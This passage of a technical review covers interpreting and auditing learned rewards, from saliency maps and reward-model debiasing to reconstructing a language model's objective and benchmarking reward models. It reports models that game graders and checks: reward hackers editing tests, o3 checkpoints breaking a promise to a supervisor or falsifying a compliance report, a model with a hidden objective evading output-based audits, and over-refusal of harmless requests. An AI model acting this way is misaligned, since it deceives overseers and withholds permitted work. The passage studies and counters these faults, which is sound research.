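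These experiments used simulated judges and small networks, so the failure rates may not carry over to other systems. The amount of data was favourable, since few robotics teams could collect 52,326 human judgements for one task.

Better-chosen comparisons can help a learned reward respond to the right feature. Chen and colleagues' method picks the recording whose rank would be most informative about the reward, and a judge places it in a single ordering. In a water-glass task with lava to avoid, the method achieved an average return of 17.7 over five runs (standard deviation 2.0), compared with 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) for ordinary preference learning. The ordinary method's results varied so much because it often settled on the wrong feature. The evidence is modest, with p-values of up to 0.1 on most tasks. The method chooses from existing recordings, so it can't help if none of them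 shows the agent stopping anywhere except at the goal.

### Saliency maps and altered inputs

Michaud and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the reward function itself. They used saliency maps, which show how steeply the reward changes with each input, such as a pixel in an image. In Atari games, where one pixel rarely matters, they instead blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the reward changed. They then altered inputs by hand to test the ideas they drew from the maps.

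Michaud and colleagues used a saliency map to find a faulty rule in the reward learned in their grid world. The true rule uses the picture from before each move to locate the goal, but the map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the picture from after the move. They guessed that it depended on whether a goal block was visible, and tested this with pictures that would never occur in the original game. The learned reward was close to 1 with no goal block, close to 0 with two blocks even though the agent had just reached one of them, and strongly negative with many blocks.

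In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display. The display changes as soon as the player earns a point, so a network can predict the reward from it without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended on the ball instead.

A saliency map measures only the reward's slope at the current input, so it can misrepresent a feature's total effect. The speed of the spinning arm had a small slope but a very large range. If the slope is 0.01 and the speed can rise by 1,000, the reward can rise by 10, whereas a feature with a slope of 1 and a range of 2 can add only 2. Tien and colleagues found the problem by plotting each feature's range beside its slope.

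Saliency maps can also draw attention to changes that make little difference to behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display from Seaquest, the learned reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared to 712 when the display was present. Removing the display also lowered the scores of policies trained on the true reward, from 1,746 to 934, so the noisier learned reward may not have caused the drop from 712 to 540.

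### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Some of what a plot shows may be potential shaping, which has no effect on how policies rank. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore search for a simpler equivalent reward and plot that instead. One version of their method looks for the potential Φ that minimises the average size of the reward:

E|r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)|

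This brings the reward for most moves close to zero, so a reader can focus on the rest. Another version minimises the change in reward from one step to the next, which produces smoother curves.

In the world of A, X and Y, the shaped reward gives 1 for left, 2 for right and −2 for each step in Y, so the absolute values add up to 5. Setting Φ(Y) to −4 and the other potentials to 0 changes the reward for right to 2 − 2 = 0 and the reward for a step in Y to −2 − 2 + 4 = 0. Only the reward of 1 for left remains, as in the original. But the two rewards differ once the right-hand path leads to X, and a plot of only the moves possible today would not show how. A team that expects the environment to change should therefore also plot moves that aren't possible yet.

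In grid worlds, Jenner and Gleave's simplification method recovered simple rewards that they had disguised with distance-based or random shaping. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations were still hard to read after simplification. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the method made the learned rewards much clearer but left some noise. It removed all the noise from shaped copies of the true reward, so the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

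### Pairs of trajectories

A plot of single moves may not show which longer behaviours a reward encourages. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead shows two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward of each. For example, a car that drives straight might average 4 and one that swerves might average 2. A search algorithm looks for pairs of short, realistic trajectories that are similar but have very different rewards.

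Ideally, the two trajectories would differ in only one respect, but they share only their starting point. The swerving car turns more sharply and also gets closer to the next lane, so we can't tell from this pair alone which difference lowered the reward. A second pair in which the car moves over gently would help.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person. After training on 800 pairs, the network predicted the average reward of new trajectories with a correlation of at most 0.60. Its input for each trajectory was a list of 46 features that the researchers had chosen, so it couldn't learn that the reward depended on anything else. The study covered one learned reward in one environment and doesn't show how much a person would learn from the pairs.

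### Rewriting responses to a language model

The reward model for a language model takes text as its input, so nobody can change a response's length or confidence by adjusting a single number. Researchers instead rewrite the response, keep its content as constant as they can, and measure the effect:

effect = r(prompt, rewritten response) − r(prompt, original response)

To test whether a learned reward responds to length, researchers repeat the same point in more words. They can test formatting by removing the markup for bold text, headings and lists without changing the words. For confidence, they might replace "can expect" with "should expect", and for flattery, add a compliment without changing the answer.

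Testing whether a learned reward responds to a feature requires someone to think of the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose features. The model reads two responses and describes behaviours that might explain why the learned reward scored one higher. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if these edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. The researchers train the first model to produce more explanations like those that passed.

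For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the new method's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those from an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes. From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, the researchers identified six possible biases, including padding, formal language, repeating the user's details and adding precise uncertainty ranges.

He and colleagues then added these behaviours to the worse response in existing preference pairs and trained the reward models further on the modified pairs. The accuracy of FsfairX on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain might have come from extra training alone. On a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, the modified pairs raised accuracy by 7.8 points and the ordinary data by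 2.5, which is better evidence that the modifications helped.

### Editing a reward model's internal features

Another approach is to find a feature inside the reward model and switch it off. At each layer, the model represents the text as lists of thousands of numbers called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because each usually helps represent many different things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates these activations into a longer list, most of which is zero for any given piece of text. An encoder turns the activations h into the list f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

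‖h − decoder(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one recognisable pattern. If an activation list is 3 times a "bold text" pattern plus 2 times a "chemistry" pattern, setting the "bold text" entry to zero before decoding would leave only the chemistry pattern.

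In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing sparse autoencoders to reduce a reward model's formatting bias without retraining it. They created 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and looked for autoencoder entries that were consistently higher for the formatted version. One responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. They then set the ten best candidates to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

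RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, shows the effect. On its Easy questions, the better response also has the more attractive style. On Normal questions the styles match, and on Hard questions the worse response has the more attractive style. Across six reward models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and about 1 on Normal.

Successful debiasing should lower accuracy on Easy, because the model can no longer use style as a shortcut. If style had no effect, accuracy would be about the same on all three sets. The average gap between Easy and Hard was 42 points before the edit and 30 afterwards, so most of the bias remained. Some of the remaining bias may come from other aspects of style, such as length.

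Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without a sparse autoencoder. This reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, where 50% is chance. They conclude that sparse features are necessary because ordinary activations mix formatting with content. But for one model, accuracy fell from 89% to 21% on Easy and rose from 47% to 82% on Hard, which suggests that the subtraction reversed the bias. A weaker subtraction might have worked better.

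Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activations rise or fall with length, paragraph count, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fix each one at its median value. This changes less than 2% of the neurons. They compared the method on RM-Bench with two corrections for length alone, a fixed penalty per character and a regression that estimates how much of each score is due to length. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

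| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Neurons | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Length penalty | GRM | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Length regression | GRM | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 |
| Length regression | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |

Shinoda and colleagues' method probably avoids large accuracy losses on Easy because it removed little of the bias, though they count avoiding those losses as an advantage. The regression left GRM with accuracies of 70%, 70% and 67% on the three sets, close to what a reward unaffected by style would score. With FsfairX, the regression overcorrected, making accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy.

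Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies the final activations h by a list of weights w to produce the score. They estimate the direction C in which h changes with an attribute such as length, and reduce the part of w that points that way:

w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

With λ = 1, changing h along C no longer affects the score. For each new dataset, the method chooses which attributes to correct based on how strongly they are related to the scores and how much each edit would change them. Across five reward models, the method raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard questions. On human preferences that conflict with style, it raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

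### Rewrites that change more than one thing

Rewrites often change more than the intended feature, although rewriting tests and edits based on rewritten pairs both assume that they don't. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response says confusingly that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but can't do so naturally. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the new sentence also made the answer clearer and more accurate, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of directness alone.

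He and colleagues had two language models rate such rewrites, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10. One of the models had also written the rewrites, and either could have missed a change like the one in the cattle example. Formatting is easier to isolate, because software can check that the words are unchanged.

Reber and colleagues proposed in 2024 that if rewriting always has the same side effect, a second rewrite can cancel it. Suppose a long response scores 2.0, its length adds 0.5 to the score, and any rewrite adds 0.3 by fixing small errors. A shorter rewrite scores 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, so length appears to add only 0.2. Rewriting the short version to make it long again gives 2.3, since the errors are already fixed, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.5. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues reserve part of their model's internal representation for changes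 that all rewrites share. Neither method helps when adding the feature itself causes the side effect. For example, adding an uncertainty range also adds a claim, which may be false.

Even a perfect rewrite can't show whether the reward should respond to the feature. Numbered steps may make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may be more complete. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that differences between annotators can separate intended features from accidental ones. The proof assumes that every annotator uses all the intended features and that no accidental feature influences every annotator. If one annotator responds to accuracy and length and another to accuracy and flattery, only accuracy is common to both. If length sways every annotator, the data can't distinguish its influence from a real preference,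 so someone has to decide whether length is part of the intended criterion.

### Features that change the score but not the policy

A feature can change a reward model's scores without changing the policy that training produces. For example, a bonus for bold text has no effect if every response the policy writes uses bold text, just as the survival bonus had no effect when every action earned it.

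A simple model of training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(k × reward) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where k measures how strongly training optimises the reward. For small k, a feature's average changes by about k times its covariance with the reward, measured among the policy's own responses to the same prompt. If a policy is equally likely to write a 100-word response with a reward of 1 or a 300-word response with a reward of 2, the covariance between length and reward is 50, so with k = 0.1 the average length rises by about 5 words.

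The covariance between reward and length can be large even if a rewriting test finds no effect of length, because longer responses may score higher for being more complete. In that case, removing a bias towards length would not stop responses from getting longer. A team therefore needs both the rewriting test, which shows whether the reward responds to a feature directly, and the covariance, which shows whether early training is likely to increase that feature.

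The evidence from trained policies is mixed. Shinoda and colleagues trained a language model, Gemma 2, on pairs of responses labeled by reward models. Average response length on one benchmark rose by 16% with labels from the unedited GRM reward model and by 14% with labels from the neuron-edited version. With labels from FsfairX, another reward model, it rose by 22% with or without the edits.

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect when they used their edited reward directly in reinforcement learning. Responses from Qwen3-4B averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original reward and 285 after training on the edited one. An independent language model rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. For a Llama model, quality was almost the same with both rewards, but the sycophancy rating was 0.11 with the original reward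 and 0.03 with the edited one, compared with 0.06 before training.

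## Can the objective of a trained language model be reconstructed from its behaviour?

A language model can learn an objective that differs from the reward used to train it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a simpler agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. No check of the reward function would have found this fault, because the reward was correct.

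An outside auditor has even less information, since the company that trained a model may not share the reward or the training records. An auditor who sees only outputs can treat them as demonstrations and apply IRL. This gives a reward that would explain the outputs but may not be the model's actual objective.

### The first reconstructions

Joselowitz and colleagues made the first attempt in 2024, using Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, both small for the time. They trained the models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward instead of human judges. They then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic text above toxic text, using a loss that weighted pairs in the wrong order twice as heavily as pairs in the right order. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the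 larger.

Next, they trained the original models again on the recovered rewards. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's toxicity rate was 12.4% at the start, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. The larger model's rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had hardly changed its toxicity rate.

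The researchers also knew that the training had targeted toxicity, and they used sentences labelled for it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which property to look for. Despite the researchers' advantage, one run produced eight rewards that classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some mostly penalised toxic text, while others mostly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task. That helps when training a new model, but an auditor still wouldn't know which reward describes the existing one.

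Later work from the same group shows that accuracy is a poor guide to which reward is right. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the learned reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. Their most accurate version raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.760 to 0.802. But the learned reward's STARC distance from the true reward also rose, from 0.709 to 0.822, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. Another version reduced the distance to 0.628 with almost no change in F1.

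Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They updated it in five rounds, each with a fifth of the data, and it narrowed each time. A model trained on the average reward from the first round avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off. Models trained on rewards from later rounds didn't do this. A wide distribution is therefore a useful warning, but a narrow one can still be centred on the wrong reward, particularly if no reward in the permitted family is right. The family in this study contained only weighted sums of fixed text features, which worked less well for helpfulness than for toxicity and predicted the preferred response in only 73% of helpfulness pairs.

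### Learning a reward from the change in behaviour

The most complete attempt so far is *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compares a model's responses before and after training. Training with human feedback usually maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy under those two pressures is

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)) / Z(x).

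Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, π₁ is the same probability for the trained model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward R is measured in units that absorb the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x,y) = log(π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + log Z(x).

A response's reward is therefore the logarithm of how many times more likely training made it, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If training tripled the probability of one response and left another unchanged, the first response's reward is 1.1 higher.

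An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could calculate this directly. Beigi and colleagues assume that the auditor can only sample responses, so they train a separate network to play a guessing game. For each prompt, the network scores one response from the trained model and four from the original, and tries to give the trained model's response the highest score. Its loss is

−log [exp(R(x,y⁺)) / (exp(R(x,y⁺)) + Σ exp(R(x,yⱼ⁻)))],

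where y⁺ is the trained model's response and the sum runs over the four others. If all five scores are equal, the network is guessing and the loss is 1.61. If y⁺ scores 2 points higher than each of the others, the loss falls to 0.43. With only one response from the original model, this would be the Bradley-Terry loss.

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels and nobody has to calculate it. The loss therefore does not determine the constant for each prompt, as with ordinary reward models.

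Two other consequences of the formula matter more to an auditor. First, the reconstructed reward reflects only what training changed. If the original model already flattered users and training left that alone, the reward will not favour flattery, even though the finished model still flatters them. Second, the auditor needs the original model, which companies often don't release.

The formula also gives a reward for any pair of models, even if the trained model has no objective. If training makes long answers three times as likely, long answers get a higher reward. The model may have learned that users value thoroughness or that its grader favours length, or it may just have acquired a habit. All of these explanations fit the same outputs, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals and planners applies too.

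### Splitting the reward into features

To make the reconstructed reward readable, Beigi and colleagues apply a sparse autoencoder to the activations just before the network's final layer. That layer is linear, so the score splits into a sum:

R(x,y) ≈ ω₁f₁(x,y) + ω₂f₂(x,y) + … + c

Each fᵢ measures how active a feature is, and ωᵢ is the reward per unit of activity. The autoencoder's training adds a penalty for errors that would change the score, so the features it learns are mainly ones that affect the reward. These features come from the auditor's network, and the language model being audited may represent things quite differently.

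The next step is to find which features reflect reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues start with a set of known bad examples, which are responses that score well despite misbehaving. For each feature they calculate

Hᵢ = (average of ωᵢfᵢ on the bad examples − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the feature's usual average contribution and its standard deviation. They flag a feature if it adds reward on the bad examples and Hᵢ is above 2.

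Suppose a "relevant answer" feature adds 3.0 points of reward on the bad examples. It usually adds 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its Hᵢ is only 0.2. An "unnecessary caveat" feature adds 0.8 points on the same examples but usually adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its Hᵢ is 3.5. The method flags the caveat feature, although the relevance feature adds more reward.

Given examples of length bias, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o read the text that most activated each one, and the features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the method flagged 19 features, which covered stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety. Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds these patterns without being told what to look for. It finds the individual features by itself,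 but someone must first supply examples of the fault, typically 100 to 500.

### How close the reconstruction came

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on five known reward models in turn and reconstructed each one. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Only one of the five reached 0.89, which the paper's introduction gives as the minimum. The two rewards ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. About 90% of the responses in the top 10% under one reward were also in the top 10% under the other, which is encouraging because training pushes a model towards high scores.

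Correlation still covers only responses that somebody has already sampled. Training searches for new responses with high scores, and can find places where the reconstruction is wrong, which is how Tien and colleagues' accurate rewards produced bad policies. Beigi and colleagues therefore ran a retraining test, in which they trained the original model on the reconstructed reward and compared the result with the model they were auditing:

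| Model | Divergence from audited model | True reward | Win rate against audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the audited model's outputs | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Audited model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ, was only 0.046 before retraining and fell to 0.024 afterwards. The true reward and the win rate are more informative. Retraining recovered about 94% of the improvement in true reward, and GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the retrained model's responses almost half the time. The reconstruction had no error serious enough for this training run to exploit.

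Direct preference optimisation did slightly better. It trains a model to prefer one set of responses to another without building a separate reward, so reproducing a model's behaviour doesn't require knowing its objective. Beigi and colleagues accept this and argue that their reward is useful because people can break it into parts and examine them. The test also used the same starting model and training settings as the original run, and training a different model might reveal errors that this test missed.

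### Detecting and removing the fault

The total contribution of the flagged features can be used to detect hacked responses. This method's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.86 and 0.91 for three kinds of fault. The training reward alone reached 0.68 to 0.72. Simple rules did well only on length bias, where they reached 0.79. The abstract reports a precision of over 90%, but precision averaged over all levels of recall was between 0.78 and 0.84.

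Beigi and colleagues then retrained the faulty models in four ways. The method that did best on most measures subtracted the flagged features' contribution from the reward, so that using them lowered the model's score. In an artificial test with a proxy reward and a known true reward, the gap between the two fell from 1.86 to 0.41. The true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38, so the proxy reward must have fallen from 5.38 to 4.79. InfoRM, the best existing method in the comparison, left a gap of 1.08. For the over-cautious model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

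The comparison gives the new method an advantage because it had labelled examples of each fault, while general remedies, such as a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, did not. The method also couldn't flag a fault for which nobody had collected examples. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a real audit would lack the known reference rewards needed to measure accuracy.

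### Two objectives with the same outputs

An auditor who looks for a model's objective in its outputs can fail to find it. Anthropic built a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a hidden objective, first training it on documents that described 52 biases of reward models. Attempts to expose the objective through the model's outputs alone failed.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a harder case. One model might write honest reports because its developers want honesty, and another because it expects its grader, an automatic process that scores its output, to reward honesty. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically, so IRL would assign both the same reward however many outputs it had.

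The researchers call the second model reward-seeking, and define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Some models mention graders in their written reasoning, but these mentions don't fully show how reward-seeking a model is. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39% to 42%.

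The two kinds of model would behave differently if they believed that the grader and the developers wanted different things. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs about what each wants and test whether its behaviour changes. This is an experiment on the model, like rerouting the path in the world of A, X and Y, and it can distinguish between explanations that no reconstruction from ordinary outputs could tell apart.

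### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest way to change the belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The researchers instead train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the claim is true. The documents describe what people and graders want but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

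Changing only the belief about the grader still gives an ambiguous result. If a model reads that graders like a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and switched. The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature and the developers want its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

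gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it − rate when the developers want it.

A positive gap means the model's behaviour agrees with the grader. For most results, the researchers first convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 1% to 10% then counts for more than a rise from 45% to 54%, because the odds increase by a much larger factor.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to gpt-oss-120b's existing lean towards graders. This explanation is plausible because the gap did move towards users compared with the untrained model. That shift also suggests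 that a change in the gap is more trustworthy than its sign.

### Results for o3 and for reward hackers

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the development of o3, saved at successive points in a training run. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so these are not the model that OpenAI released. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, covering neutral choices of coding style such as single or double quotes, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the other party was users, the leadership or EU law. This increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

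A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a task, and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
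| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so that figure doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. The rate fell to 9% when the model learned that the grader valued honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a compliance report, gave a similar pattern.

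The method also picked out two models known to hack their rewards. Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. With this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Since the documents never mentioned editing tests, the models had probably learned something more general than that one behaviour.

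### How far to trust the belief test

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better, which would enlarge every gap. However, gaps that didn't involve the grader changed little, and the researchers' own checks also count against this explanation. If some documents were more convincing than others, that could favour one party, but it couldn't easily produce a rise between checkpoints given the same documents.

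A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The model may not be reward-seeking, or it may have failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow fault such as reward hacking to unrelated situations. If implanted beliefs have only a shallow effect on behaviour, the test could miss reward-seeking. More capable models might also detect the change to their beliefs.

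The belief test fine-tunes the model, but its conclusions are meant to apply to the original. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the two models on a broad set of unrelated prompts, so fine-tuning may have had side effects. The test also compares only the parties named in the documents, so it would miss an objective that involves none of them. Reconstruction can at least find a feature that the auditor hadn't named in advance, and it needs only sampled outputs, whereas the belief test requires permission to retrain the model.

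## Does a reward model's test score predict the behaviour it will produce?

Training a policy on a reward shows what behaviour that reward produces, as in Beigi and colleagues' retraining test, but each candidate requires a full training run. Teams choosing between dozens of reward models for a language model usually rely on a benchmark score instead.

The usual score is ranking accuracy. Each test item has a prompt, a response known to be best, and one or more worse responses. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the best response above all the others, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. With one worse response per item, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

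The test score should predict how well the reward model works in training and in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two reward models can have the same accuracy but opposite effects on behaviour. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly about half the time, gives a confident wrong answer about half the time, and almost never writes garbled text, which would be worse than either.

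| Response | How often the policy writes it | Reward from model 1 | Reward from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Confident but wrong | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Garbled | Almost never | 1 | 0 |

Each reward model ranks two of the three possible pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 67%. But when each selects the response it scores highest from four generated by the policy, model 1 selects a correct one 94% of the time, failing only when all four are wrong. Model 2 selects a correct one only when all four are correct, which happens 6% of the time. Training the policy on model 2 would also make wrong answers more common.

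An item with all three responses would show the difference, because only model 1 ranks the correct answer first. But adding responses to an item doesn't help if the models fail on different prompts. A reward model that fails on tax law can have the same score as one that fails on poetry, and a team building a tax adviser needs to know which one fails on tax law.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 items. Most have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing on those items gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, which makes it less likely that a reward model was trained on them. The items cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

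A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among right answers. Otherwise, training could teach a policy to always say "red". *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes more specialised benchmarks, including ones for long documents and images.

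Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The first version compared a good response with one bad response, while the second compares it with three, and this change alone could explain much of the drop. A reward model that scores the good response above any one bad response 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Developers may also have tuned their models to the first version. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself.

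The new benchmark score predicted the results of best-of-n selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses per prompt on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result across the tasks was 0.87. However, the models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A difference of two points between leading models may still mean little.

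For training, however, the benchmark could identify very weak reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to averages of around 60. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide a late decline, so the reward models may have differed more than these results suggest.

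Some reward models with high scores barely improved the policy. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu 3 but was trained differently afterwards. Sharing a pretrained model is therefore not enough to ensure that a high-scoring reward model improves the policy much. Results also fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

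The prompts matter because a reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar material. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that training itself moves the policy further and further from the responses that the reward model learned from. It is less clear why the later training of the underlying model matters so much. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the data and methods behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

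### Higher scores, worse policies

A more accurate reward model can even produce a worse policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small classifiers to read a language model's activations and decide whether a response met each item on a list of criteria. They then trained the same policy with judges built on language models of four sizes:

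| Size of judge (parameters) | Judge's F1 on test responses | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, so every judge helped, but the judge with the best test score helped least. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave too many responses nearly full marks. The training method compares responses to the same prompt, so nearly equal scores would leave it little to learn from. Ranking accuracy can't detect this problem because it measures only whether the order is right, so correctly ordered scores of 0.99 and 0.98 count as much as 0.9 and 0.2.

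Xie and colleagues trained only one policy with each judge, so part of the pattern may be chance. They also refitted the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on a smaller sample before using it for training, so its test score doesn't describe exactly the same judge that trained the policy.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious failure. It compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The models had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks, scoring 87.9% and 88.5% respectively on pairs from RewardBench 2. The policies trained on them both earned steadily more reward, but the quality of the RRM-32B policy collapsed while that of the Qwen3-14B policy improved.

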